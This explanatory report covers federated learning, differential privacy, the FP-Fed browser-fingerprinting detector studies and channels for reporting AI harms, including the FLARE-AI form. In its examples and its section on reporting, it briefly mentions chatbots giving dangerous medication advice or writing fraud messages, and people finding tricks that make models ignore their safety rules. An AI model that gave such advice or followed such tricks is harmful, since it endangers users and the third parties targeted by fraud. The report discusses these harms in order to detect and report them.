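# Detecting AI misuse from users' devices: federated learning, differential privacy and reports of AI harm

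## What are federated learning, differential privacy and a report of AI harm?

Companies that offer AI chatbots need to know when their models cause harm, for example by recommending a dangerous dose of a drug or writing messages for a fraudster. The simplest way to find out is to store every prompt and response in central logs that staff and software can search. But those logs hold people's medical worries, work documents and private quarrels, and many users would rather the company did not keep them. Federated learning and differential privacy might ease this conflict. In federated learning, many devices train one shared model, each keeping its raw data and sending only model updates. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result.

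*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system for a similar problem, in which a provider wants to learn how people use its AI tools and where the tools fail. The provider never sees any individual's data, even during processing, and receives only totals with a formal privacy guarantee. Google runs the system in production and has used it to sort transcripts from its Recorder app by topic, among other things. Harm is harder to detect than topics because it is rarer and people often want to hide it.

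### Training a model without collecting the data

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning with phones in mind. Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds:

1. A server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends each one the current model.
2. Each device trains that model for a few passes over its own data.
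3. Each device returns the retrained model or, equivalently, an update: the difference between the retrained model and the one it received.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to devices with more data, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and after local training one of the model's parameters is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, respectively. The server computes 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44, and does the same for every other parameter.

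McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models gave a bad result when the models had started from different random values, but gave a better model than either one when they had started from the same values. This is why the server starts every round by sending out one common model. Phones have slow uploads and usually take part only while charging on wi-fi, so the number of rounds matters a good deal. Having each phone do more training between rounds cut that number by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with the standard method.

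According to McMahan and colleagues, federated learning is best suited to problems where the data is sensitive or bulky, no public substitute is as good, and the labels follow naturally from what the user already does. When a keyboard predicts the next word, the user's typing shows within a second whether the prediction was right. A phone gets no such feedback on whether a chatbot's medical advice was dangerous, so that label has to come from somewhere else.

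The update can expose private data even when the raw data stays on the phone. For example, if a simple text model takes a list of words as its input, the non-zero entries in the update reveal exactly which words the user typed.

A company often needs a count or a rate rather than a model. In *Federated Analytics*, Ramage and Mazzocchi (2020) gave that name to computing such numbers over data that stays on devices, frequently without machine learning. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) write that engineers see the aggregated results but nothing from any particular device. For example, a company could use federated learning to train a classifier that recognises scam messages, then use federated analytics to count how many phones the classifier flagged this week.

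### What differential privacy guarantees

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) explains the idea through an old survey technique for embarrassing questions. Suppose a company asks 1,000 users whether its chatbot gave them harmful advice last week. Each user flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, the user answers truthfully. If it lands heads, the user flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

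A user who did get harmful advice now says "yes" with probability 3/4, and a user who did not says "yes" with probability 1/4. A single "yes" is therefore weak evidence about the person who gave it, but the company can still estimate the share of users affected. If that share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so the company can estimate p by doubling the observed share and subtracting 1/2. If 100 of 1,000 users are affected, about 300 say "yes": 75 of the affected and 225 of the rest. The estimate is 2 × 0.30 − 0.5 = 0.10, which matches the true share.

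The formal definition generalises this. Let M be a randomised procedure, and let x and y be any two datasets that differ in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

In the survey, the two probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0. A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together, which takes more noise. At ε = 0.1, they can differ by only about 10%.

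The δ term allows for rare failures, which can be severe. NIST, the US standards agency, points out in the 2023 draft of its guidance that a procedure could publish the full record of one person out of n and still satisfy the definition if δ is larger than 1/n. With a million users, δ should therefore be far below one in a million.

Privacy loss also adds up over repeated releases. Ten analyses of the same data at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 1, and a weekly count at ε = 0.1 reaches a total of 5.2 in a year if it includes the same people's data every week.

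The guarantee covers only what a person's participation adds. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study that finds smoking causes cancer, and an insurer that then raises a smoker's premiums. The smoker is worse off, but the study would have reached the same finding without him, so under this definition it has not breached his privacy.

### Protecting one record or one person

"One person's data" in that definition can mean different things. NIST's draft gives the example of a café that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the guarantee protects single purchases, an observer cannot tell whether she bought 610 or 611, but may well be able to tell that she bought more than 200. The final guidance is Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025).

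Privacy guarantees also weaken when one person contributes many conversations. Dwork and Roth show that a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for a group of k records. If someone has 20 conversations in a dataset, each protected at ε = 0.5, their combined guarantee is ε = 10. The probability of an output can then differ by a factor of up to about 22,000 depending on whether their conversations are included.

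Protecting everything a participant contributes takes more noise than protecting a single example. Ganesh and Charles (2025) note in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that the extra noise grows with the size of the model, but that federated learning often uses this stronger protection because a phone typically holds many examples from one owner. The usual method shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size, so no participant can move the average by more than a known amount. It then adds noise in proportion to that amount.

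Readers cannot tell from the published ε which kind of protection applies. The Google system that Cheu and colleagues describe treats each upload as a separate unit, so a customer who wants protection per user per week must have each device upload once a week. The engineers plan to remove that limitation.

### Who adds the noise

In the coin-flip survey, users add the noise themselves before the company sees anything. This is local DP, and it doesn't require users to trust the company. In central DP, a trusted server sees every true contribution and adds noise to the total.

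Trusting the server makes the count much more accurate. At the survey's ε of 1.1, a central server could count the 100 affected users exactly and then add random noise of typically about one person. The coin-flip estimate would typically be off by 20 or 30. With a million users, the central error stays at about one, while the local error grows to several hundred. NIST's example of local DP in practice is Apple's count of emoji use, which gives useful results only for the most popular emojis.

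Secure aggregation is meant to give the accuracy of central differential privacy without a trusted server. The server can compute the sum of many contributions but can't recover any single one. In a simple version, two phones agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. Each message looks like noise on its own, but the secret number cancels when the server adds the messages together.

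The sum can still reveal one person's contribution. If the server's operator secretly runs 99 of 100 participating accounts (Sybil accounts, which pose as separate people), it can subtract their contributions from the sum and read the one that remains. Some systems therefore also have each phone add a small share of noise, so that the total noise matches what central DP would have added. This is hard to build at scale. In *FP-Fed*, Annamalai, Bilogrevic and De Cristofaro (2023) trained a private federated detector of scripts that track people by their browser's characteristics, and they stayed with central DP partly because of this difficulty.

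An alternative is a trusted execution environment (TEE), isolated hardware that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove which code it is running. In the design of Cheu and colleagues, a phone first checks a public log for the software that manages the encryption keys and for the list of programs allowed to process its data. It then encrypts the data and uploads it with that list. The key service, itself inside a TEE, releases decryption keys only to programs on the list, and the system releases only results with DP noise. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a similar check, in which the operator publishes the code for audit and each device confirms that it is connected to genuine hardware running that code.

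A TEE can run a language model as well as add numbers. Google uses one to run a model with about four billion parameters that classifies transcripts, a job that would strain many phones. An operator may still learn something from the length of encrypted messages, from timing or from patterns of memory access, and Cheu and colleagues say their system does not yet prevent this. A TEE's protection also depends on the chip maker not colluding with the operator.

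### Measuring a detector

None of this shows whether a detector works well. In an invented example, a detector examines 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are truly harmful. The base rate, which is the share of truly harmful cases before any detector is applied, is 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

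Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, which is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because this detector gets 98.6% of cases right, while one that never flagged anything would get 99%.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUPRC, summarizes the detector's performance as a number between 0 and 1. A detector that scored conversations at random would have an AUPRC close to the base rate, about 0.01 in this example. The same AUPRC can therefore be impressive on one dataset and ordinary on another, so the 0.86 that Annamalai and colleagues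 report for FP-Fed at ε = 1 has to be judged against the base rate in their data.

### Who holds the evidence

Evidence of harm can leave a user's device in two ways without the company reading everyone's conversations. One is an on-device signal, which is anything the device computes about possible harm without the user acting, such as a classifier's flag. The other is a harm report, a message a person deliberately sends to say that an AI system produced or did something harmful. How well either works depends heavily on who was harmed.

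Sometimes the person harmed is the user, or the user at least notices a bad answer. For example, a man asks a chatbot whether he can combine two medicines, follows its advice and ends up in hospital. He has the conversation, knows what happened next and has no obvious reason to hide either. Even a company with complete logs would not know he went to hospital. He could report it through a feedback button or a complaint form, provided he connects his illness with the advice. Browser fingerprinting is similar, because the person whose device detects the script is also the person the script is tracking.

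The situation is very different when the user is the misuser, the person who uses the system to cause harm. Suppose a fraudster has a chatbot write fifty messages that pretend to come from a bank. The prompts and responses are on his device and, if the company keeps logs, on its servers. He will not report himself, and he controls the device that any on-device signal must come from. The standard threat models for DP help little here. NIST lists four, and all of them treat the people who supply the data as trusted because they have no incentive to harm their own privacy. That is a fair assumption about privacy, but it gives no reason to expect the fraudster's device to send accurate data.

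The victim may also be a third party who never uses the system, like the woman who receives one of those messages and loses her savings. She has the message and knows how much she lost, but she does not have the prompt and probably cannot tell which model wrote the text, or whether one did. She may not have an account with the company either. If the company keeps logs, it has the prompt and the text but does not know that anyone lost money. To connect her loss to the model, someone has to compare her message with a record of what the model wrote. If the company keeps no logs, the only full record may be on the fraudster's own device.

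## How does private federated learning detect fingerprinting scripts, and how well?

Websites usually recognise a returning visitor with a cookie, a small file that the visitor can see and delete. Browser fingerprinting recognises visitors without storing anything. When a page loads, the browser runs scripts, small programs that come with the page. A fingerprinting script collects details such as the screen size, graphics hardware and installed fonts, and combines them into an identifier. Few other browsers have the same combination, so a company whose script runs on many sites can follow one person between them. Deleting cookies doesn't prevent this, and fingerprinting can work even in a private browsing window.

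Annamalai and colleagues illustrate fingerprinting with a script that detects fonts. The script creates a canvas, an area of the page where programs can draw. It sets the font to the first name on a long list, measures how wide the word "example" would be, and repeats this for each name. If the device has the font, the browser returns the word's width in that font. Otherwise, it returns the width in a default font. The widths reveal which of the listed fonts the device has, without the script requesting a list of installed fonts.

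None of these steps is suspicious by itself. A drawing program also measures text, and a site may need the screen size to lay out its pages. Some sites use fingerprinting to catch fraud or bots. Fingerprinting has no agreed definition, so a detector has to rely on patterns, such as a script that repeats the same measurement in dozens of fonts.

### Why crawlers miss scripts

Researchers usually collect scripts with a crawler, a program that opens thousands of pages automatically. Crawlers rarely get past login pages or CAPTCHAs, and many sites detect and block them. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular sites with four browser set-ups. A version of Chrome's engine running without a visible window was blocked on 15% of sites, compared with 7% for the other set-ups. They also found that 46% of sites checked for properties that exist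 only in automated browsers. Such a site may let a crawler in but send it different scripts from the ones a person would get.

Annamalai and colleagues compared manual browsing with automated crawling on 300 of the most popular sites. They visited each site by hand, logging in where they could, solving CAPTCHAs and accepting cookie notices, and found 220 fingerprinting scripts. An ordinary crawler found 54 on the same sites. A crawler disguised to look like a person's browser found only 43, although the disguise should have helped. The researchers suspect it found fewer because some bot detectors fingerprint only visitors who look suspicious.

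Users' browsers load the missing scripts every day, but collecting what those browsers see would expose people's browsing histories. Even a summary of a script's behaviour can reveal which page a user visited. If a hospital's page on HIV treatment loads a script with an unusual pattern of behaviour, anyone who finds that pattern in a user's data can infer that the user visited the page. Annamalai and colleagues' system, FP-Fed, therefore keeps the summaries on each device and trains a shared detector with differentially private federated learning.

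### What the browser records and how it labels it

In FP-Fed's design, a modified browser records each script's calls to APIs, the built-in functions that scripts use to draw text, play a sound or read the battery level. It represents each script as a row of 1,514 numbers. Of these, 684 are call counts, one for each API that might help identify a device. The other 830 are custom features describing how the script made its calls, such as whether it filled a canvas with a gradient.

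All of these numbers describe what a script does when it runs. Earlier detectors also analysed the source code, but that analysis takes more computing power than many phones can spare, and tools that scramble code without changing its behaviour can defeat it.

Training also needs a label for each script, and the browser produces this itself with a fixed rule from an earlier detector called FP-Inspector. A script counts as fingerprinting if it matches any of four patterns:

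| Technique | What varies between devices | Pattern that triggers the label |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas font | Which fonts the device has | The script sets more than 20 fonts and measures text more than 20 times |
| Canvas | How the device draws the same text | The script writes styled text and exports the image, without calling "save", "restore" or "addEventListener" |
| WebRTC | Network addresses exposed by the browser's calling feature | The script opens a connection and reads its address details |
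| Audio | How the hardware processes sound | The script uses any of five audio functions |

A short rule can label fingerprinting scripts without anyone having to inspect them, because fingerprinting can be recognised from a handful of function calls. Whether a chatbot's advice about a medicine is dangerous depends on the drug, the dose and the patient, and no rule this short would capture that.

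A trained model might be useful even though the browser can already apply the rule. The rule's designers kept it narrow to avoid false accusations, so it misses some scripts, and a model might learn to recognise those from their resemblance to the ones the rule catches. In the earlier work on FP-Inspector, a trained classifier found 26% more fingerprinting scripts than hand-written rules did. But Annamalai and colleagues score FP-Fed against the rule's labels, so they count it as a mistake when the model correctly flags a script that the rule missed. Their results therefore show how well private training can reproduce the rule, but not how many additional fingerprinting scripts the model can find.

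### Training with noise

Some features may run into the thousands while others are always 0 or 1, and a model trains poorly on such a mixture. Developers usually rescale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1. In federated learning, no single device has the data to calculate the overall average, so FP-Fed has randomly chosen devices send their own average for each feature, capped at a fixed maximum. The server combines these averages, adds noise and sends the result back, then repeats the process for the variance.

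This step uses some of the privacy budget before training begins, but it still improved results in most of the tests. At ε = 1, it raised the AUPRC by up to 20.8%.

Training then follows an algorithm called DP-FedAvg, which runs in the same rounds as federated averaging but limits the size of each update and adds noise. Let W be the total number of participants and q the probability that the server picks any one of them in a given round. Once a browser has trained on the scripts it has met and worked out its update, Δ, three steps follow:

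1. The browser measures the length of the update, written ‖Δ‖, by squaring every number in it, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the length exceeds a limit S, the browser multiplies the whole update by S/‖Δ‖, which shrinks it to length S. This is called clipping.
2. The server adds up the updates and divides by qW, the number of participants it expects in a round.
3. The server adds Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to every parameter. The noise has standard deviation σ = zS/(qW), where z is a setting that the operator chooses.

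Because clipping limits each update to length S, no participant can move the average by more than S/(qW), and σ is z times that amount. Suppose W is one million and q is 1 in 10,000, so about 100 people take part in a round. If S is 1, one person can move the model by at most 0.01. With z = 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, which is enough to obscure any one person's contribution but small compared with a change that most of the 100 updates share. Unlike ordinary federated averaging, this version gives no extra weight to participants with more data.

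Annamalai and colleagues kept the number of participants per round at about 100 regardless of the size of the total pool. With a larger pool, qW and so the formula for σ stay the same, but a smaller z achieves the same ε because each person is less likely to take part in a given round. The chance is 1 in 100 in a pool of 10,000 and 1 in 10,000 in a pool of a million. An outsider who studies the finished model therefore has much less reason to think that any particular person in the larger pool contributed to it.

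The model is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It has about 1,500 weights, few enough to train on an ordinary phone. The stated ε covers everything one participant contributes, in the rescaling step and every round of training.

### How well FP-Fed performed

The researchers tried to load the home pages of 20,000 popular websites and succeeded with 18,300. Most failures returned an error message that sites typically send to bots or visitors who have not logged in. The pages yielded 181,633 different scripts, of which the rule labelled 752, or 0.41%, as fingerprinting. The researchers used 80% of the scripts for training and kept the rest, including 150 fingerprinting scripts, for testing.

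Annamalai and colleagues then simulated the participants. In the version of their paper presented at the NDSS security conference, each participant visits 100 sites, with popular sites far more likely to be picked, and holds the scripts from those sites. The table gives the AUPRC for models that use all 1,514 features, averaged over five runs.

| Participants | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | No DP noise |
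|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

For comparison, a model trained centrally on all the training scripts scored 0.97, and models that participants trained only on their own data averaged 0.78. The 0.86 is a strong result because random scoring would get about 0.004, the base rate in this data.

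Splitting the data across devices barely reduced performance, since the federated models without noise did about as well as the central one. Nearly all the loss came from the noise. With 10,000 participants and ε = 1, the shared model scored 0.61, while an average participant training alone would have reached 0.78. A browser maker with a small user base therefore could not offer strong privacy without giving users a worse model than the average user could train alone.

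Small differences in the table mean little. With a million participants, the score at ε = 5 is slightly lower than at ε = 1, even though the noise is weaker. Annamalai and colleagues report that these results lie within two standard deviations of each other, and a test set with 150 fingerprinting scripts is too small to distinguish scores this close. The paper is also inconsistent about the score for a million participants at ε = 10, which is 0.95 in the introduction but 0.94 in the table of results and closing discussion.

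Most of the model's errors were missed fingerprinting scripts rather than false alarms. This suits the task, because a false alarm may amount to wrongly accusing a company of tracking people.

Recording 1,514 features on every phone would take a lot of resources, so the researchers looked for a smaller set. They began with 109 call counts that Chrome already records for APIs that Chrome's developers consider especially revealing. With these counts alone, the AUPRC stayed below 0.8 even without noise, and below 0.6 at ε = 10. Adding more call counts helped only a little.

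The researchers got a much better result by adding the 40 most informative of the remaining features (17 call counts and 23 custom features). This brought the total to 149 features, of which 126 were call counts. The paper's summary mistakenly lists 149 call counts plus 23 custom features. With a million participants and ε = 1, this 149-feature set scored above 0.8, about as well as all 1,514 features. One reason is that the noise in the rescaling step grows with the number of features, so dropping uninformative ones reduces it.

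One of the most useful additions was a count of how often a script checks the battery level. The labelling rule doesn't include battery checks, but scripts that match the rule often make them. This is some evidence that a model can pick up signs of fingerprinting that the rule leaves out.

People also browse differently, and some may encounter only one kind of fingerprinting. To test how this affects detection, the researchers limited a growing share of participants to scripts of a single type. At ε = 5, detection performance fell sharply only when more than 80% of participants were limited this way. The researchers also built a browser extension to measure how recording affects page performance. The extension lowered a standard page-performance score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.0018 on average and 0.078 at worst.

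### Testing with real people

FP-Fed was built because crawlers miss scripts, but all of its training data came from a crawler. For *Beyond the Crawl*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic (2025) later collected data from people. They recruited 30 Chrome users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and gave each one 100 sites to visit, 3,000 in all. They asked the users to open at least ten pages per site, accept cookie notices and solve CAPTCHAs, while an extension recorded what the scripts did. A crawler then opened the same 14,895 pages.

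The people met 695 fingerprinting scripts and the crawler met 498. Counted by site, the people found fingerprinting on 471 sites, and the crawler missed it on 211 of those, or 45%. The missed sites fall into four groups:

- On 15 sites, the crawler could not load the site at all.
- On another 15, the fingerprinting happened on login or account pages.
- On 46, it happened only on inner pages, such as individual posts.
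- On the remaining 135, it happened on a home page that the crawler had loaded without any apparent trouble.

The researchers revisited 11 of the 135 home pages by hand to find out what had gone wrong. Five ran a bot check after the page had loaded, and four began fingerprinting only after the visitor accepted cookies. They could not explain the other two.

The 45% depends partly on the crawler's setup. It deliberately ignored cookie notices so that the study could test which actions trigger fingerprinting, and a crawler that clicked "accept" would probably have found some of the missing sites. Other factors made the gap between the crawler and the participants look smaller. A bug stopped the extension from recording scripts inside iframes (embedded pages), so the participants' total is too low. Participants were also told to open login pages without logging in, so the study missed any fingerprinting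 behind the login. The crawler also had a list of inner pages that people had already found, unlike the crawlers in earlier fingerprinting studies.

The people's sessions also contained signals that were missing from the crawler's fingerprinting scripts. For example, some scripts read details of the browser's built-in PDF viewer, which differ between browsers. Fingerprinting scripts made several of these calls about seven times as often as other scripts did. A detector trained only on the crawl would not have learned to associate these calls with fingerprinting.

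### Starting from public data

For this second study, Annamalai and colleagues changed FP-Fed by first training the model on the crawler's scripts. These came from public pages and contained nobody's browsing history, so this stage needed no noise and used none of the privacy budget. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the people's data with DP-FedAvg, again simulating a million participants. Private training works better from this starting point because the noisy updates only have to adjust a model that already works.

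They compared the result with a model trained centrally, without noise, on the crawl alone, and tested both models on scripts from the people's sessions. The ± figures are standard deviations across five splits of the data.

| | Fine-tuned, ε = 1 | Fine-tuned, ε = 5 | Fine-tuned, ε = 10 | Crawl only, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.03 |
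| Precision | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| Recall | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.08 |
| False alarms | 3.4 ± 2.6 | 3.0 ± 2.8 | 3.0 ± 2.8 | 7.0 ± 3.2 |

Annamalai and colleagues conclude that training on real sessions gives a better detector. Its average AUPRC is higher, at 0.98 ± 0.02 compared with 0.96 ± 0.03, but the error ranges overlap. Each test set had about 139 fingerprinting scripts, so a few scripts could account for the difference. The researchers acknowledge the wide ranges and attribute them to the small number of fingerprinting scripts.

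The increase from FP-Fed's earlier 0.86 to 0.98 at the same ε cannot safely be credited to pre-training, because the two studies used different sites and scripts, and fingerprinting was about twice as common in the later one. More importantly, the crawl-only model had already scored 0.96 before any private training. Private fine-tuning added at most 0.02, and the noise had so little effect that the score was the same at ε = 1 and ε = 10.

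Both models also faced an easier test than a newly deployed detector would. The crawl and the test data came from the same pages, so many test scripts had presumably appeared in the pre-training data.

The high scores therefore depend heavily on having a good public substitute for the private data. Anyone can visit a website and record its scripts, even if the record is incomplete. Private conversations with a chatbot are harder to replace. A company could pre-train a misuse detector on invented or donated conversations, but the fingerprinting results do not show how closely those would have to resemble real ones.

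### What the simulations leave open

No one has yet trained FP-Fed across a large number of real devices. In the first study, the million participants were all samples from one crawl. Together they made 100 million simulated visits to 18,300 sites, an average of about 5,500 per site, and the good scores depend on many people encountering the same scripts in this way. In the second study, the million participants were samples from the sessions of 30 people, who visited assigned sites rather than browsing as they normally would. To protect these people, the researchers left out adult and gambling sites, among others.

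In the second study, the 30 volunteers sent their features to the researchers' server, and the resampling then spread each volunteer's scripts across many simulated participants. The published ε limits what the model can reveal about one simulated participant. It estimates the protection that people would get in a real deployment, not the protection that the volunteers had.

A real deployment would also have to handle phones that go offline or drop out halfway through a round. The privacy calculation assumes that the server picks each participant at random with a known probability, and unreliable phones break that assumption. Other researchers have developed training methods that avoid this problem, but these do not fit FP-Fed directly because it uses a different kind of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights.

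The server is another weak point because it receives each participant's update without encryption or noise. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator might be able to work out whether particular records were in someone's data. They accept this as a compromise because they consider an update less sensitive than a browsing record. They did not test poisoning, in which participants send false updates, for instance to teach the model that a certain tracker's script is harmless.

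The labelling rule dates from 2019. If trackers adopt a technique that the rule does not cover, every browser will label it harmless and the model will train on that mistake. Retraining the model each month would not help until someone updated the rule.

### Later detectors and Chrome's plans

*SoK* (Rieder, Raschke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies that built detectors for web trackers and found that both simple and complex designs had for years achieved percentage scores in the 80s or 90s. FP-Fed's contribution was to reach that range without collecting anyone's browsing data. Later fingerprinting studies have mostly returned to crawling websites for data.

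*Byte by Byte* (Nikkhah Bahrami, Cutler and Bilogrevic, 2025) describes ByteDefender, a fingerprinting detector trained centrally on a crawl of the 100,000 most popular websites. The paper's third author, Igor Bilogrevic of Google, also worked on both federated studies. ByteDefender analyses bytecode, the compact instructions into which Chrome translates a script before running it, and classifies each function in the script separately. This is useful because every fingerprinting script in the paper's data also contained functions that did something else, so blocking a whole script could break the page.

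ByteDefender learns only from public pages, without involving users' browsers, so it has no private data to protect and needs no noise. Each user's browser holds a list of signatures of known fingerprinting functions and checks new functions against it, which added about 4% to page loading times. The drawback is that the crawler never sees scripts that run only for real people, a problem FP-Fed was meant to solve. ByteDefender also takes its labels from rules for the same four techniques.

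Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues report 84.0% precision, 85.1% recall and 98.9% accuracy for individual functions. They say the test data kept the original proportions, in which about one function in 87,000 does fingerprinting. The figures cannot all be right at that rate, because a detector that is wrong 1.1% of the time would raise more than 900 false alarms for every fingerprinting function, and its precision would be close to zero. The figures are consistent only if fingerprinting was far more common in the test data than on the web.

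ByteDefender also had trouble with disguised code. A whole-script version of the detector caught just 0.1% of fingerprinting scripts after the researchers ran them through a common scrambling tool. It caught 92.1% after they added scrambled scripts to the training data, but this fix depended on knowing which tool to prepare for.

Google's own plan for Chrome also used a central list. According to Google's *Script Blocking*, the company identified code that many sites use for fingerprinting, crawled the web for copies of it and listed the domains that served them. Chrome would block scripts from those domains when they appeared on other companies' sites, but only in Incognito, its private browsing mode. Rizvi (2025) announced in *Intent to Ship* in July 2025 that the feature would arrive in Chrome 140, and reported that a trial on 1% of users had brought no complaints of broken pages.

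The feature never launched, and by 17 October 2025 Google (2025) had marked it "Do not launch" on a status page that gives no reason. There is no public sign that any browser has adopted FP-Fed either.

One of the original arguments for FP-Fed has also weakened. In 2024, Annamalai and colleagues expected fingerprinting to spread because Chrome was about to phase out third-party cookies, which advertisers use to track people across sites. Chrome has since dropped that plan. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, confirmed that Chrome would continue to let users choose whether to allow these cookies.

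## How do people report harmful AI outputs today?

A harm report depends on a person noticing that something went wrong, suspecting an AI system and taking the trouble to tell someone, whereas a browser can flag a fingerprinting script without its user noticing anything.

The man who went to hospital after following a chatbot's advice on combining two medicines could press a feedback button under the answer or fill in a form on the company's website. The button identifies the answer, so the app can send the conversation with his complaint. On a web form, he has to describe the answer himself or paste it in. Either way, he gives up some privacy, but only for a conversation he chose to share.

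Someone at the company then has to decide how urgent the report is and who should deal with it. A reviewer will usually want to ask the same model the same question and see whether it gives the same advice. If it does, the company can retrain the model or add a filter for questions about those medicines. If the report is about another user's conduct, the company can close that user's account. The company may take no action on a report that is too vague to check.

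### Twelve places to send a report

In *FLARE-AI*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting problems with AI. They recorded which problems each system accepts, what information its form collects and what the recipient does with the report. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The experts commented on early versions of a new reporting form, and security researchers tested it by reporting real flaws they had already found.

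The table shows eight of the 12 systems. Security researchers use the platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne to report flaws to companies. CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE are US organisations that work on software security. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm.

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
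| OpenAI, "Report Content" | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
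| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Of the four company channels in the table, only OpenAI's "Report Content" form suits the man in hospital. The other three are for vulnerabilities, such as a trick that makes a model ignore its safety rules, and Google sends complaints about content to separate channels. OpenAI's form covers only eight kinds of information, the fewest of the 12 systems. He also can't use it anonymously, which may put him off when the conversation is about his health.

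Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and all three appear in the table. Anonymity may not be enough for someone who fears being the only accuser. Such a person might file a complaint only if it stayed sealed until others had made the same one.

Even specialists have trouble finding the right form. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that these channels existed, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and some people who discover a way around a model's safety rules simply post it on social media. Hospital patients are probably no better informed, but the study has little direct evidence about them because its 49 experts came from AI companies, universities, security bodies and policy organisations, mostly in North America and Europe.

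Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even though several companies' models may have the same weakness. Anyone who wants to tell every affected company has to find and complete a separate form for each one.

### Short forms and useful reports

The people who file reports wanted short forms, since a long form discourages them from finishing it. But the people who review the reports wanted enough detail to act, because without it they may be unable to find the fault.

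Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, how the user reached it and the user's location, since laws differ between countries. Most forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several sizes and versions, some with an extended reasoning mode, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. The man in hospital may know only that he asked "the chatbot". If the reviewer tests a newer version and gets sensible advice, the company may close the case while the older version keeps giving dangerous advice inside another company's app.

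A feedback button could fill in most of these details automatically, at least within the company's own app. Longpre and colleagues took a different approach, because they wanted one form to work for every company. Their system, also named FLARE-AI, opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, whether real or synthetic?

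The answers determine which questions follow. The man would answer yes, no and no, so he would see questions about the harm but not about attackers. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, so he can file a brief report and a security researcher can file a detailed one. He can then download the report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, or send it to any of several dozen companies, agencies and databases. The report is in a format that software can read, so a recipient can sort it automatically.

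Security researchers who tried early versions of the form found ambiguous terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, and the designers fixed these. The designers have not yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or better ones, and leave this to future research. Distributing reports more widely would also spread fabricated reports as widely as true ones.

### When the evidence is illegal

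People who report child sexual abuse material face a legal problem. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a family beach scene and receives a sexual image of a child. Saving the image and attaching it to a complaint may be a crime, even if the person only wants to report it. Some laws against possessing or sending such images impose strict liability, which means a prosecutor need not prove bad intent.

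Of the 12 systems Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database provides guidance on this within its own reporting process. Google's vulnerability programme directs researchers to a separate page for illegal content. If a reporter answers yes to the third opening question in FLARE-AI, the normal process stops and the form lists the authorities to contact.

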